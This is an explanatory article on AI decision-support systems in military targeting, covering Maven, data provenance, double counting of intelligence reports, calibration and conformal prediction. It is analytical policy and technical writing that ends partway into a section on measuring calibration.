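# AI decision support in military targeting: uncertainty, data provenance, abstention and automation bias

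## How a target recommendation is produced and approved

In military targeting, armed forces choose what or whom to attack, decide in what order, and match a weapon or some other action to each target. Until recently, analysts, planners and military lawyers did most of this work by hand. Several armed forces now give part of it to decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. That person, the operator, may be an analyst reviewing a single image or a commander approving a whole list. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate hand-built decision trees. Developers now train such systems on data instead. The operator's decision depends heavily on what the software shows and how long the operator has to look at it.

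### The targeting cycle

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle because the results of one strike affect the choice of the next target. The six phases below come from the U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. The right-hand column draws mainly on Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*.

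| Phase | What people do | What software can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The commander sets the aims of the campaign | Little so far, apart from wargames that may shape the aims indirectly |
| Target development | Analysts propose targets, check them and put them on lists | Detects objects, scores persons, proposes and ranks targets |
| Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to the effect they want | Compares weapons, may help estimate harm to civilians |
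| Decision and force assignment | The commander approves all or part of the list, and staff assign forces | Displays ranked options and passes on the orders |
| Planning and execution | Units plan and carry out the strike | Tracks the target, indicates which weapons are available |
| Assessment | Analysts judge what the strike achieved | Helps estimate damage |

A person, object or place becomes a target in the second phase, which starts when an analyst or software nominates it. Intelligence agencies vet the nomination by checking whether the intelligence and analysis behind it are sound. Staff validate the target by checking whether it still plays its supposed part in the enemy's system and whether an attack would comply with the law of war. They are meant to keep checking until the strike takes place or someone drops the target. Staff then place the candidate on a list of permitted targets,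 a list of restricted targets or a no-strike list, and rank the targets for attack by priority for the commander.

A target record stores what a site is, where it is and the supporting evidence. In a U.S. air operations centre, the strategists, the intelligence officers who support the day's missions and the team that assesses results all use the same Joint Targeting Database. An error in an entry can therefore spread through the whole cycle, although the U.S. Air Force also expects the units that plan the mission to check that the data they receive are valid.

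Some facts in a target record are much easier to establish than others. A sensor can register a building's size, shape and heat, but staff usually cannot observe its function directly. The U.S. Air Force concedes that reaching a plausible conclusion about function may take "speculation and much deductive and inductive reasoning". Image software can detect a lorry at a gate far more easily than anyone can establish that the building behind the gate is an ammunition depot.

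How much checking is possible depends on the time available. Deliberate targeting applies when staff can still include the target in a plan or in the air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reports that the planning behind that order takes 72 hours. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for this and planned targets that have to change. The U.S. Air Force says it is a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed sites and dynamic targeting with moving ones. A building, for example, can be a dynamic target if someone notices it too late to include it in the order.

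For dynamic targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) use six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Operators detect something, establish where and what it is, keep it under observation, choose a weapon and obtain approval, strike, and then judge the result. In a reservation printed with NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2022), Italy places positive identification of the target in the "fix" step. Identification that analysts would otherwise have days to examine then happens in the same short sequence as the attack, so an existing label from a database or a model has more influence.

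### What the software does, and how it differs from an autonomous weapon

Four kinds of software matter here, and a single product may contain all of them. Image recognition, or computer vision, uses models trained on pictures to mark vehicles, weapons or aircraft in drone and satellite feeds. Data fusion combines data from different sources on one display. Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with ship transponder signals and social-media posts, and can alert users when conditions they have set are met.

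Software that scores people compares their calls, contacts and movements with those of people whom analysts already suspect. It gives each person a similarity score, which can be used to rank a population. If the original suspicions were wrong, the scores reproduce the mistake. Large language models summarise reports, answer questions in plain English and draft possible courses of action.

These kinds of software fail in different ways, which is why Wood and colleagues object to blanket criticism of "military AI". A vision model may fail on terrain unlike its training images. A scoring model may flag a person whose innocent habits resemble a fighter's. CSET's guidance for commanders warns that language models can also present false information confidently and make up a justification for it. An operator who asks such a model why it ranked a building first may get a fluent answer that has little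 to do with how it produced the ranking.

Decision-support software is not an autonomous weapon. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, and states have argued for years about rules for such weapons. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

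The line is less firm in practice. The American Patriot air-defence system can fall on either side of it depending on a setting. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage, and in automatic mode the system fires by itself. A similar shift can happen without a change of setting if the operator becomes what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver" of recommendations.

### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

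The best documented of these systems is the American Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The operator sees a map that combines the available feeds, and computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in live video and satellite images. The operator can select a target, compare nearby aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same program. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, have been added to answer queries and find patterns across thousands of detections.

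Use of Maven has spread quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every U.S. combatant command had it by March 2026. In October, the Marine Corps made it available to all Marine commands, including the reserves.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, counted 179 data sources feeding the system at U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown. The best-known claim about targets also comes from Manson's book, but accounts differ on what its figures measure. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that American forces went from hitting fewer than a hundred targets a day to a thousand with computer vision, and then to 5,000 with language models, according to officials of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency,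 which ran part of the programme. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives the last two figures as the number of targets that the system can process.

The second reading fits the strike record better. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that, according to defence officials, they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war. That averages about 500 a day, a tenth of the supposed capacity, though the first day accounted for more than 1,000. Manson cautioned in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that even this tempo "doesn't have to be because of AI". All these figures count targets and don't measure the share that the software or the analysts identified correctly.

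Discussions of AI in military targeting almost always mention two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel reportedly locates and evaluates structures such as buildings, bridges and tunnels by processing drone footage, intercepted communications and data on how people move. Lavender is reportedly a database of people, each with a risk score that software computes from telephone metadata, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence. It ranks them by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Wood and colleagues note that most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human must approve every lethal action, and how its forces used Lavender in practice remains in dispute.

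### One building, four questions

This hypothetical case shows what can go wrong between the data and the approval. An image-recognition model marks a long, low building at the edge of a town. Fusion software links the building to a target record that reads "ammunition depot". The operator has two minutes to decide whether to approve the target. She sees the label, the number 0.9 next to it and an approval button.

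She might begin with the system's stated confidence, which is useful to her only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. If the software labels 100 buildings as depots at 0.9 confidence, about 90 should be depots. If only 60 are, an operator who takes the 0.9 at face value will expect 10 mistakes and get 40. Even with good calibration, if operators approved 1,000 buildings at exactly 0.9 and no later check removed any, about 100 would not be depots. Calibration describes a long run of cases, so she cannot use it to determine whether the one building in front of her is a mistake.

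She would also want to know the provenance of the data behind the label, meaning where it came from, when it was collected and what has been done to it since. The entry "ammunition depot" may come from an eight-year-old photograph, and a clinic may have moved in since. Three reports that appear to confirm one another may all come from the same informant. The number 0.9 doesn't reflect either problem unless someone designed the software to account for it.

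Perhaps the software should have given no label, for example because cloud hid half the roof, or because the model was trained on pictures of deserts and this town lies in wooded hills. Abstention means that the system gives no recommendation on a case, which can then go to an analyst or wait for another drone flight. Abstaining on most buildings saves little labour, but a system that never abstains will sometimes display a guess in the same form as a well-supported finding.

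The operator may open the image and look for its date, or she may approve the recommendation because the last forty labels seemed fine. Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy or the available evidence warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting automated advice that is at least as good as one's own judgment. An operator who saw the software mistake a barn for a depot last week may now dismiss correct labels as well. If her unaided judgment is worse than the software's, her distrust can also lead to deaths.

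Doing well on one of these points does not make up for failing on another. A model may be very well calibrated on its test images and still be wrong about a building that has changed hands since it was photographed. The screen may show the date of the photograph, but this does not help if nobody reads it.

### The military case, and the worry about approval

Armed forces have good reasons to want this software, the most obvious being the volume of data. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software takes over the collecting, analysts could in principle have more time for judgment.

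Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI tools do in seconds what used to take hours or days. The most quoted figure on staffing comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reports that about 20 people in the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison is between an exercise and a war two decades apart, and much besides Maven changed in that time.

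The software might also spare civilians. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, errors that happened despite large staffs and elaborate procedures. Software might detect a conflict between records that a tired officer overlooks, or map the hospitals and water mains around a target. There is much less published evidence for this than for gains in speed. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour, but gives no error rates from before or after Maven's introduction.

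The central worry is that human approval may become a formality. Cooper insists that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and no one has shown that Maven works otherwise. His assurance covers who decides, but not how well that person can examine the case. Maven's ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a passage of Probasco's report that appears in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That would leave one person 3.6 seconds for each decision, or 72 seconds if a cell of 20 shared them evenly. Not all of these decisions would be target approvals, but it is hard to see how anyone could trace the history of a target record in that time.

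In Manson's account, as GZERO Media recounts it, an army artillery targeter distrusted the software at first, came round to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged what it did. This is one man's experience. Accepting quickly might be sensible if the recommendations were nearly always right, but he could not see the grounds for them, so he had no way of telling whether they were.

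## Keeping the sources, age and history of the data attached

An operator can examine the evidence behind a recommendation only if the software has kept it. People and programs condense the information several times before the operator sees it. For example, an analyst describes a photograph in two sentences, a database reduces the sentences to a category, and a model combines the category with other inputs to produce a number. Much of this condensing is useful because nobody could read every file before approving a target. It does harm when it permanently removes the date, the source, a colleague's disagreement or the degree of confidence.

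### From the photograph to the approval button

The hypothetical ammunition depot might pass through these seven steps on its way to the operator.

| Step | What exists at this point | What tends to disappear | What preserving it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A satellite photograph from 2018 | The date and viewing conditions, once someone crops the image or pastes it into a slide | An identifier and a collection time that stay with every copy |
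| Analyst's note | "Probably an ammunition depot. A colleague thinks it is a farm store." | The whole note, if it sits in a tool with no link to the target database | A link between the note and the database entry |
| Database entry | "Ammunition depot" | The word "probably" and the colleague's view | Fields for confidence and dissent, and separate dates for the evidence and the last edit |
| Fusion | One symbol on a map | Which record supplied which fact, and whether the records share an origin | A link from each fact to its original source |
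| Model score | 0.9 | The inputs, the model version and any gaps in the data | A stored list of inputs and versions for every score |
| Summary | "Multiple sources confirm a depot." | The hedges and the number of separate origins | A citation for each claim that leads to the exact passage |
| Screen | A label, a number and a button | Whatever the designers had no room for | The age of the evidence beside the label, and the rest one click away |

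Dates are especially easy to confuse. A target record can have one date for the photograph, another for the last analysis of the site and a third for the last edit. If a clerk corrects a spelling mistake today, a field called "last updated" shows today's date, even if the photograph is eight years old. A proper review can also make old information look current if the reviewer only looks at the same photograph again.

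Disagreement among analysts is lost because a category field holds only one value. The entry looks the same whether three analysts agreed on "ammunition depot" or two outvoted a third. To preserve the disagreement, the database has to store the minority view and the reason for it, and preferably the observation that would settle it, such as whether guards stand at the gate at night.

### MIDB and MARS

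The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the main American store of target records. The database dates from the 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for target lists and no-strike lists.

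*Defense Intelligence* (2020), an audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, found that MIDB relied heavily on manual updates and could not hold all the information forces needed. MIDB also fed hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations tools. One outdated label can therefore appear on many screens, where it may look like agreement between systems.

Updating target data by hand takes a long time. In the mid-2010s, some data on low-priority places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old, according to a former senior intelligence official cited in a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times carried. In 2017, staff began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the critical ones alone took more than a year.

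Analysts who can't update the data on every site have to choose which to update first. Before the 2026 war with Iran, they started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones for later, according to a CNN report summarised in Aydogan (2026), *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. This order makes sense if the main worry is losing track of a missile launcher. But the use of a fixed building can change, and a missile sent to the old coordinates will then accurately hit the wrong target.

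New information may also fail to reach the database. Analysts enter remarks on imagery in at least two systems that historically have not been connected to the database. A 2019 remark about changes at a site in Minab, Iran, stayed in such a system, and in February 2026 an American missile hit the school there.

DIA began developing a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), in 2018. The plan was for software to take in much of the data automatically, including publicly available information, and to track forces as they move. In 2026 both databases are in use, and the full move to MARS is years behind schedule.

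Faster updating alone will not make the records better. Only certain defence organisations may write or change MIDB records in a given field, whereas DIA wanted anyone in defence intelligence to be able to in MARS. GAO found it unclear how DIA would check all these entries in time. It also doubted whether the technology was mature enough to validate the automated steps in a way that analysts could follow. These were early findings about a system still in development, but letting more people and programs correct old entries also lets more of them introduce mistakes.

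Data that MARS shares with other systems was to carry roughly ten tags. That is too few to hold a target's history, but the tags could include the date of the evidence and an identifier that links to the full record.

### Grades and citations

Intelligence services recorded the quality of their sources long before they had software that fuses data. NATO's system gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. A forum post by Valentina Dragos reproduces the definitions from NATO's 2003 standard.

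| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. An F means that nobody has used the source before, not that the source is bad.

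The definition of grade 1 guards against counting the same report twice. An analyst may give a 1 only if it is certain that the information comes from a different source than the information already on file. Otherwise, the best possible grade is 2. This safeguard is incomplete because the analyst may base a 2 partly on the number of earlier reports, which may all repeat one another.

Neither the letter nor the number gives the age of the information, so a B2 report from 2018 has the same grade as one from yesterday. People also interpret the grades differently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to rate information with various combinations of grades. The analysts judged highly credible information from an unreliable source (E1) more likely to be accurate than improbable information from a completely reliable source (A5), but they judged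 A5 more trustworthy. Earlier research that Kelly and colleagues review found that people mostly give matching grades, such as A1 or B2, although they are supposed to judge source and information separately. Converting B2 into a fixed probability in software would therefore require separate evidence of how often B2 reports turn out to be true.

American intelligence agencies also have rules for citing sources, set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), requires a numbered note wherever a judgment depends on a source. The Federation of American Scientists dates the directive to January 2015. Each note states who produced the information, when they issued it and how a reader can find it. The note should lead to the most original usable source,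 so an analyst who relies on a photograph should cite the photograph and not a later report describing it.

Under ICD 206, analysts also describe what affects a source's quality, which can include its age, possible deception by the enemy, and an informant's access and motives. They should do so when a source's information dates from a very different time than its publication, as when a new report relies on an old photograph. The directive strongly encourages a short statement on the sources as a whole, including which ones corroborate or contradict one another. An operator with two minutes would probably get more from that statement than from a list of 30 documents.

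However, the directive covers only the types of product that agencies designate, which need not include entries in a target database. In urgent military operations, it also lets an agency send out a product without all its sources and reissue it with them within 30 days, by which time the strike may be long over.

### One target record as a graph

Notes at the end of a document help a human reader, but software needs the same information in a form it can search. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a general model for this in *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013). In this model, an entity is a thing, such as a photograph or a database entry. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as a satellite pass or an analyst's review. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an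 entity or activity.

Labelled links connect these elements. One kind of link records which activity generated an entity, and another records which entity someone derived from an earlier one. Others name the agent responsible and the organisation on whose behalf that agent acted. The graph of the hypothetical depot could contain the following:

- A satellite pass in 2018 generated a photograph, and the satellite company is the responsible agent.
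- An analyst used the photograph in a review and wrote a note on behalf of her agency.
- A clerk derived a database entry from the note. In 2024 another clerk corrected the coordinates, which produced a revision of the entry.
- In 2025 an informant reported ammunition in the building. The agency derived a cable from his report, and an allied service derived its own report from it. A language model then derived a summary from the cable.
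- This morning, an image-recognition model used a frame of drone video and generated a detection of a long, low building.
- A fusion program used the revised entry, the cable, the allied report, the summary and the detection, and generated a nomination with a score of 0.9.

If the software follows the links back from the nomination, it finds that the five inputs come from only three origins: the photograph, the informant and the drone video. The newest evidence is a few hours old but supports only the shape and position of the building. All the evidence about what is inside comes from 2018 and 2025. A single date for the whole record would hide this difference in age, so each claim needs its own date.

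If the informant turns out to have been lying, the software can also follow the links forward from his report to every cable, summary and nomination that derives from it. Without the links, staff would have to search for copies by hand, and they might not recognise a paraphrase.

Moreau and Missier warn that an activity may use one entity and produce another without the first influencing the second. For example, a scoring model can load a document that hardly affects the score, so a list of inputs does not explain the result. A complete provenance graph can still contain a false report or a link that someone entered wrongly. The W3C model therefore lets users record where the provenance itself came from, including who made each link and when.

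### Counting one report three times

The informant's report illustrates how a missing link can change a recommendation. Suppose that, before the report arrives, one in ten buildings of this kind is an ammunition depot. The odds are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that such a report is five times as likely if the building is a depot as it would be if it were something else. This factor of 5 is the report's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by it:

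(1/9) × 5 = 5/9, which is a probability of 5/14, or about 36 per cent.

The cable, the allied report and the summary all repeat the informant's claim. If the software treats them as three independent reports, it multiplies by 5 three times:

(1/9) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/9, which is a probability of 125/134, or about 93 per cent.

The assessment of the building has gone from "probably not a depot" to "almost certainly a depot", although nobody has learned anything new. This double counting can happen even if every report has an honest and accurate grade.

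The same problem arises in robots and vehicles that combine several estimates of a position. *State Estimation* (2026) shows that a program that combines an estimate with itself, as if the two were independent, halves the calculated variance (the square of the typical error). A position with a typical error of 10 metres then appears to have an error of about 7 metres. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), shared maps, shared assumptions and data that already contain other data can all have this effect. Graf (2026) adds in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in groups of sensors that work together.

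Covariance intersection is a method of combining estimates when nobody knows how far they depend on one another. Call the variances of two estimates P₁ and P₂ and the variance of the result P. For independent estimates, the usual rule is

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂.

Covariance intersection gives the estimates weights that add up to one:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂, with w between 0 and 1.

The combined position uses the same weights. If both estimates have a variance of 100, the usual rule gives a combined variance of 50. Covariance intersection gives 100 for any w, so a copied estimate adds no certainty. *Resilient and consistent multirobot cooperative localization with covariance intersection* (2021) gives the form of covariance intersection for any number of estimates.

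Covariance intersection can still reduce the overall error when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose a satellite locates a building to within 10 metres east to west and 20 metres north to south, while a drone does the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a typical error of about 12.6 metres in each direction. The usual rule would give 8.9 metres, but only if the errors were known to be independent.

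A comparable rule for the informant's report raises each likelihood ratio to the power of a weight, with the weights adding up to one. With three equal weights, each report contributes the cube root of 5. Multiplying the three contributions gives 5, so the probability stays at 36 per cent. This is correct if the reports are three copies of the same one. The correct probability for three independent reports would be 93 per cent, so the rule would be far too cautious and the operator might wait for confirmation that she already has.

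With a provenance graph, the software can count reports with a common origin once, multiply the likelihood ratios of independent ones and use the cautious rule only when the history is missing. If two of the three reports came from the informant and the third from an unrelated telephone intercept of equal strength, the odds would be 25 to 9, or about 74 per cent.

The graph can show separate origins for reports that share the same error. Two informants may have heard the same rumour, or a decoy may deceive both a satellite and a drone. Covariance intersection assumes that each input's stated uncertainty is correct. If an input has a stated accuracy of 2 metres but is off by 50, the method will not correct it.

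### What language-model summaries add

A language model can condense dozens of reports into a paragraph that an operator has time to read. The paragraph may contain citations, but they don't guarantee that the model used or understood the documents cited. A cited document may not exist, or it may concern another building. The model may also have shortened "possibly a depot" in the document to "depot" in the summary, which is the hardest of these errors to notice because everything else matches.

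CSET warns that language models can make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. A neat citation could add to this risk by giving the impression that someone has already checked the claim. Even a fairly low error rate matters in a long summary. If we assume, for illustration, that 5 per cent of citations fail to support their claims and that the errors are independent, a summary with 20 citations has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one bad citation.

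A simple program can check whether a cited document exists and whether a quoted sentence appears in it, but someone has to read the sentence and the claim to judge whether one supports the other. Showing the exact passage next to the claim in the summary, with the passage's date and source grade, can make this quicker. A second language model could do a first check, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the summary, especially if the two had similar training data.

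AI-written text can also re-enter the system as a source, making the evidence appear to grow without anyone lying or making an obvious mistake. If an officer saves the summary in a shared folder, another model may find it a week later and treat it as a new report. That model's summary would then cite two documents as confirming the depot: the original cable and the paraphrase. If someone saves that summary too, the next search will find three documents.

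Part of the remedy is to follow ICD 206's existing rule and cite the most original source, which here is the informant's report. A more recent American standard for open-source intelligence, ICS 206-01 (2024), also covers how analysts should document their use of AI tools, according to Pangea Research. The software could label all generated text, keep its links to the documents it came from and not count it as additional evidence. This works as long as people use the links, but a paragraph that someone copies into a new document by hand looks like any other text.

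### The price of showing the sources

The first serious objection to showing all this to the operator is secrecy. If only four people have access to a building, a report that describes a particular room on a particular day may be enough to identify the informant. Details of a photograph can reveal what a satellite can see. The operator may not have clearance for the source, and an allied operator is even less likely to have it. GAO noted that classification rules already made it hard to share new data among American agencies and with allies.

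Agencies can protect sources by giving readers different levels of access to source details. ICD 206 allows them to omit parts of a citation if the full citation would be classified higher than the main text, as long as authorised readers can still find the source. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for tearlines, which are versions of a report at the lowest classification that still protects the source. An operator might then read "one human source, usually reliable, 2025, no independent confirmation" and see, without learning the informant's name, that the case is weaker than "multiple sources" would suggest.

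Preventing double counting is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because someone has to know that two reports share an origin. The software could give each source a meaningless code and count reports with the same code only once. But the code would show which reports came from the same person, and a spy who collected enough of those reports might work out who that person is. It would be safer for a small office with full access to count the separate origins and pass on only the number, though this would add some delay.

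Another objection is that operators who receive the full history of every record will soon stop reading it. ODNI also tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources. The usual reply is to keep the screen simple and show a warning only when the evidence is older than a set limit, all the reports have one origin, analysts disagree or an input is missing. A missing history may also be a reason for the system to give no recommendation.

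Such checks can also use outside information. According to the Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps might flag an anomaly for a person to review. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that Palantir, which says it is "not responsible for the underlying data" in Maven, has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target. When no warning appears, the screen must show whether the software checked the record and found nothing or never checked it. Otherwise the operator may take the lack of a warning to mean that the record is sound.

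People can also ignore warnings. Aydogan cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets flagged old records before the war with Iran, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move faster. U.S. officials have not confirmed this. If it is true, the information about the records' age reached the people who approved the targets but did not stop them.

A stricter measure is to give each record an expiry date, after which it cannot go forward for approval until someone has confirmed it with new evidence. Different facts would need different limits. The position of a bridge may stay accurate for decades, the use of a building for months and the position of a lorry for minutes. A commander could still be allowed to override the limit, but would have to give their name and a reason.

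Rechecking takes people and satellite time. Confirming 10,000 records once a year would require 40 checks on each of 250 working days. If each check took half a working day, that would occupy 20 analysts full time. A force could reduce the work by keeping unconfirmed records for reference and rechecking them only when someone wants to nominate the site as a target, but the delay would then come just before the attack, when commanders are least willing to accept it.

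An old entry on a no-strike list should trigger a new check but, unlike a target record, remain in force until someone has shown that it is wrong. When the record of an ammunition depot expires, forces may not attack the depot until they have looked again. If the entry for a hospital expired in the same way, the hospital would lose its protection because nobody had found time to check on it.

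## How uncertainty is estimated, and where the estimates fail

A complete record of sources shows what a recommendation is based on, but not how likely it is to be right. Decision-support systems usually express that likelihood as a score between 0 and 1, such as the 0.9 beside the hypothetical ammunition depot. Developers have good methods for producing these scores and checking them against known answers. But the methods suit only some of the questions that matter before a strike, and they depend on new cases resembling old ones.

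### What the 0.9 could refer to

The operator might take the 0.9 as the answer to any of four questions:

- Does the image show what the model says it shows?
- Is the target record still current?
- Is the building a lawful target?
- What will happen if forces strike it?

Developers can estimate the probability that an image label is correct by running the model on thousands of images whose content they already know and calculating the share it labels correctly. An agency could similarly estimate the probability that an old record is still correct. If it rechecked a random sample of 100 depot records from 2018 and found 80 still correct, 0.8 would be a sensible starting estimate for another depot record from that year.

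*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates the legal decision that forces may attack a class of people or objects from the factual decision that a particular person or object belongs to it. Software mostly helps with the factual decision, often through proxies, which are observable signs that tend to go with membership. A uniform is a strong proxy, while frequently changing phones, which Lavender reportedly used as a sign, is a weak one. If analysts know the truth in enough cases, they can measure how often people with certain signs belong to an armed group, but that frequency cannot settle whether membership makes someone a lawful target. Software may also be unable to establish the facts. *Artificial Intelligence* (Ogîgău-Neamțiu, 2026) points out that software may detect a rifle but cannot determine whether the person carrying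 it is a combatant, a hunter or someone defending a home.

The effects of a strike depend on both physics and human behaviour. Tests can show how often a bomb lands within a few metres of its aim point, but predicting whether a family will be in the building tonight or how the enemy will respond is much harder. CSET tells commanders to keep these two kinds of prediction separate, because nobody has accurate models or direct observations of the human behaviour involved.

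Some of the probabilities can be combined. If the image label has a 0.9 chance of being right and, given that, the record has a 0.8 chance of being current, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the case for attacking the building depends on both, the chance that the case holds is at most 0.72, even though nobody can put a number on the legal judgment. A screen that shows only the 0.9 overstates the chance that the case holds.

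### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

Statisticians distinguish two reasons for doubt about a label. The first is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which arises when the data do not contain the answer. An ammunition depot and a farm store may have identical roofs, and more pictures of roofs would not help to tell them apart. This kind of doubt calls for a different sensor or a source on the ground. The second is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, where the model has trained on too few similar examples. A model trained in deserts may fail on a building in wooded hills that it would label correctly after more training. More training data would help here, as would an analyst who knows the terrain.

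An ordinary image classifier gives a score that doesn't separate the two. It computes a raw number z for each possible label and converts these numbers into shares that add up to one:

share of label i = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(zⱼ) over all labels).

If the raw numbers are 4 for "depot", 1 for "farm store" and 0 for "workshop", "depot" gets a share of 0.94. The shares add up to one however strange the picture is. If "clinic" is not among the labels, the model will still classify a clinic as one of these three.

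These scores tend to be too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer classification errors. The simplest remedy they found, and often the most effective, was temperature scaling, which divides every raw number by a constant T before the conversion. With T = 2, the depot's share falls from 0.94 to 0.74. Developers choose T using labelled examples held out of the training data. Scaling does not change the order of the labels, so, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, accuracy stays the same. But the same T applies to every picture, so it cannot distinguish familiar terrain from unfamiliar terrain.

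Ensembles are better at revealing ignorance. Developers train several models on the same task, with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and compare their scores. If five models all give the depot 0.6, the matching scores suggest that the uncertainty comes from noise, because the picture itself is ambiguous. If they give 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.06 and 0.04, the average is still 0.6, but the individual scores are close to certainty in opposite directions, which suggests that the training data did not settle how to classify such a picture.

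For an average score p̄ of 0.6, the total variance is p̄(1 − p̄), or 0.24. This is the sum of the average of p(1 − p) over the models, which represents noise, and the variance between the models' scores, which represents ignorance. When all five models give 0.6, the whole 0.24 is noise. In the other case, where the models disagree, only 0.04 is noise and 0.20 comes from disagreement. An operator who sees only the average cannot tell the two cases apart. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right either, since five models trained on the same desert pictures may make the same mistake in the woods.

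### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the operator a list of possible labels instead of a single label with a score. Suppose developers set aside 99 labelled images and accept an error rate of 10 per cent. For each image, they subtract the score of the correct label from 1, so a high value means the model gave the correct label a low score. They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.75. In general, for n images and an accepted error rate α, they take the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

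For a new image, the software then lists every label with a score of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the scores are 0.55 for "depot", 0.35 for "farm store" and 0.10 for "clinic", the operator sees "depot or farm store". The method guarantees that

P(the list contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α,

which is 90 per cent here. Statisticians call this a coverage guarantee, though "coverage" in this sense has nothing to do with the share of cases on which a system gives an answer. The guarantee applies to any model, however poor. A poor model simply produces longer lists.

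The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new image with any of the 99 would not change the probabilities. This is reasonable if all 100 images are random draws from the same area and period, but it fails if the 99 were taken during an exercise last year and the new image comes from a war this year.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all the buildings that the software processes. If 50 of 1,000 buildings are clinics, a system with 90 per cent coverage may leave the correct label off the lists for 100 buildings, including all 50 clinics. Developers can set a separate limit for clinics if they have enough labelled pictures of them. The error rate may also be much higher than average among the smaller group of buildings that the software nominates as targets.

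### Measuring calibration

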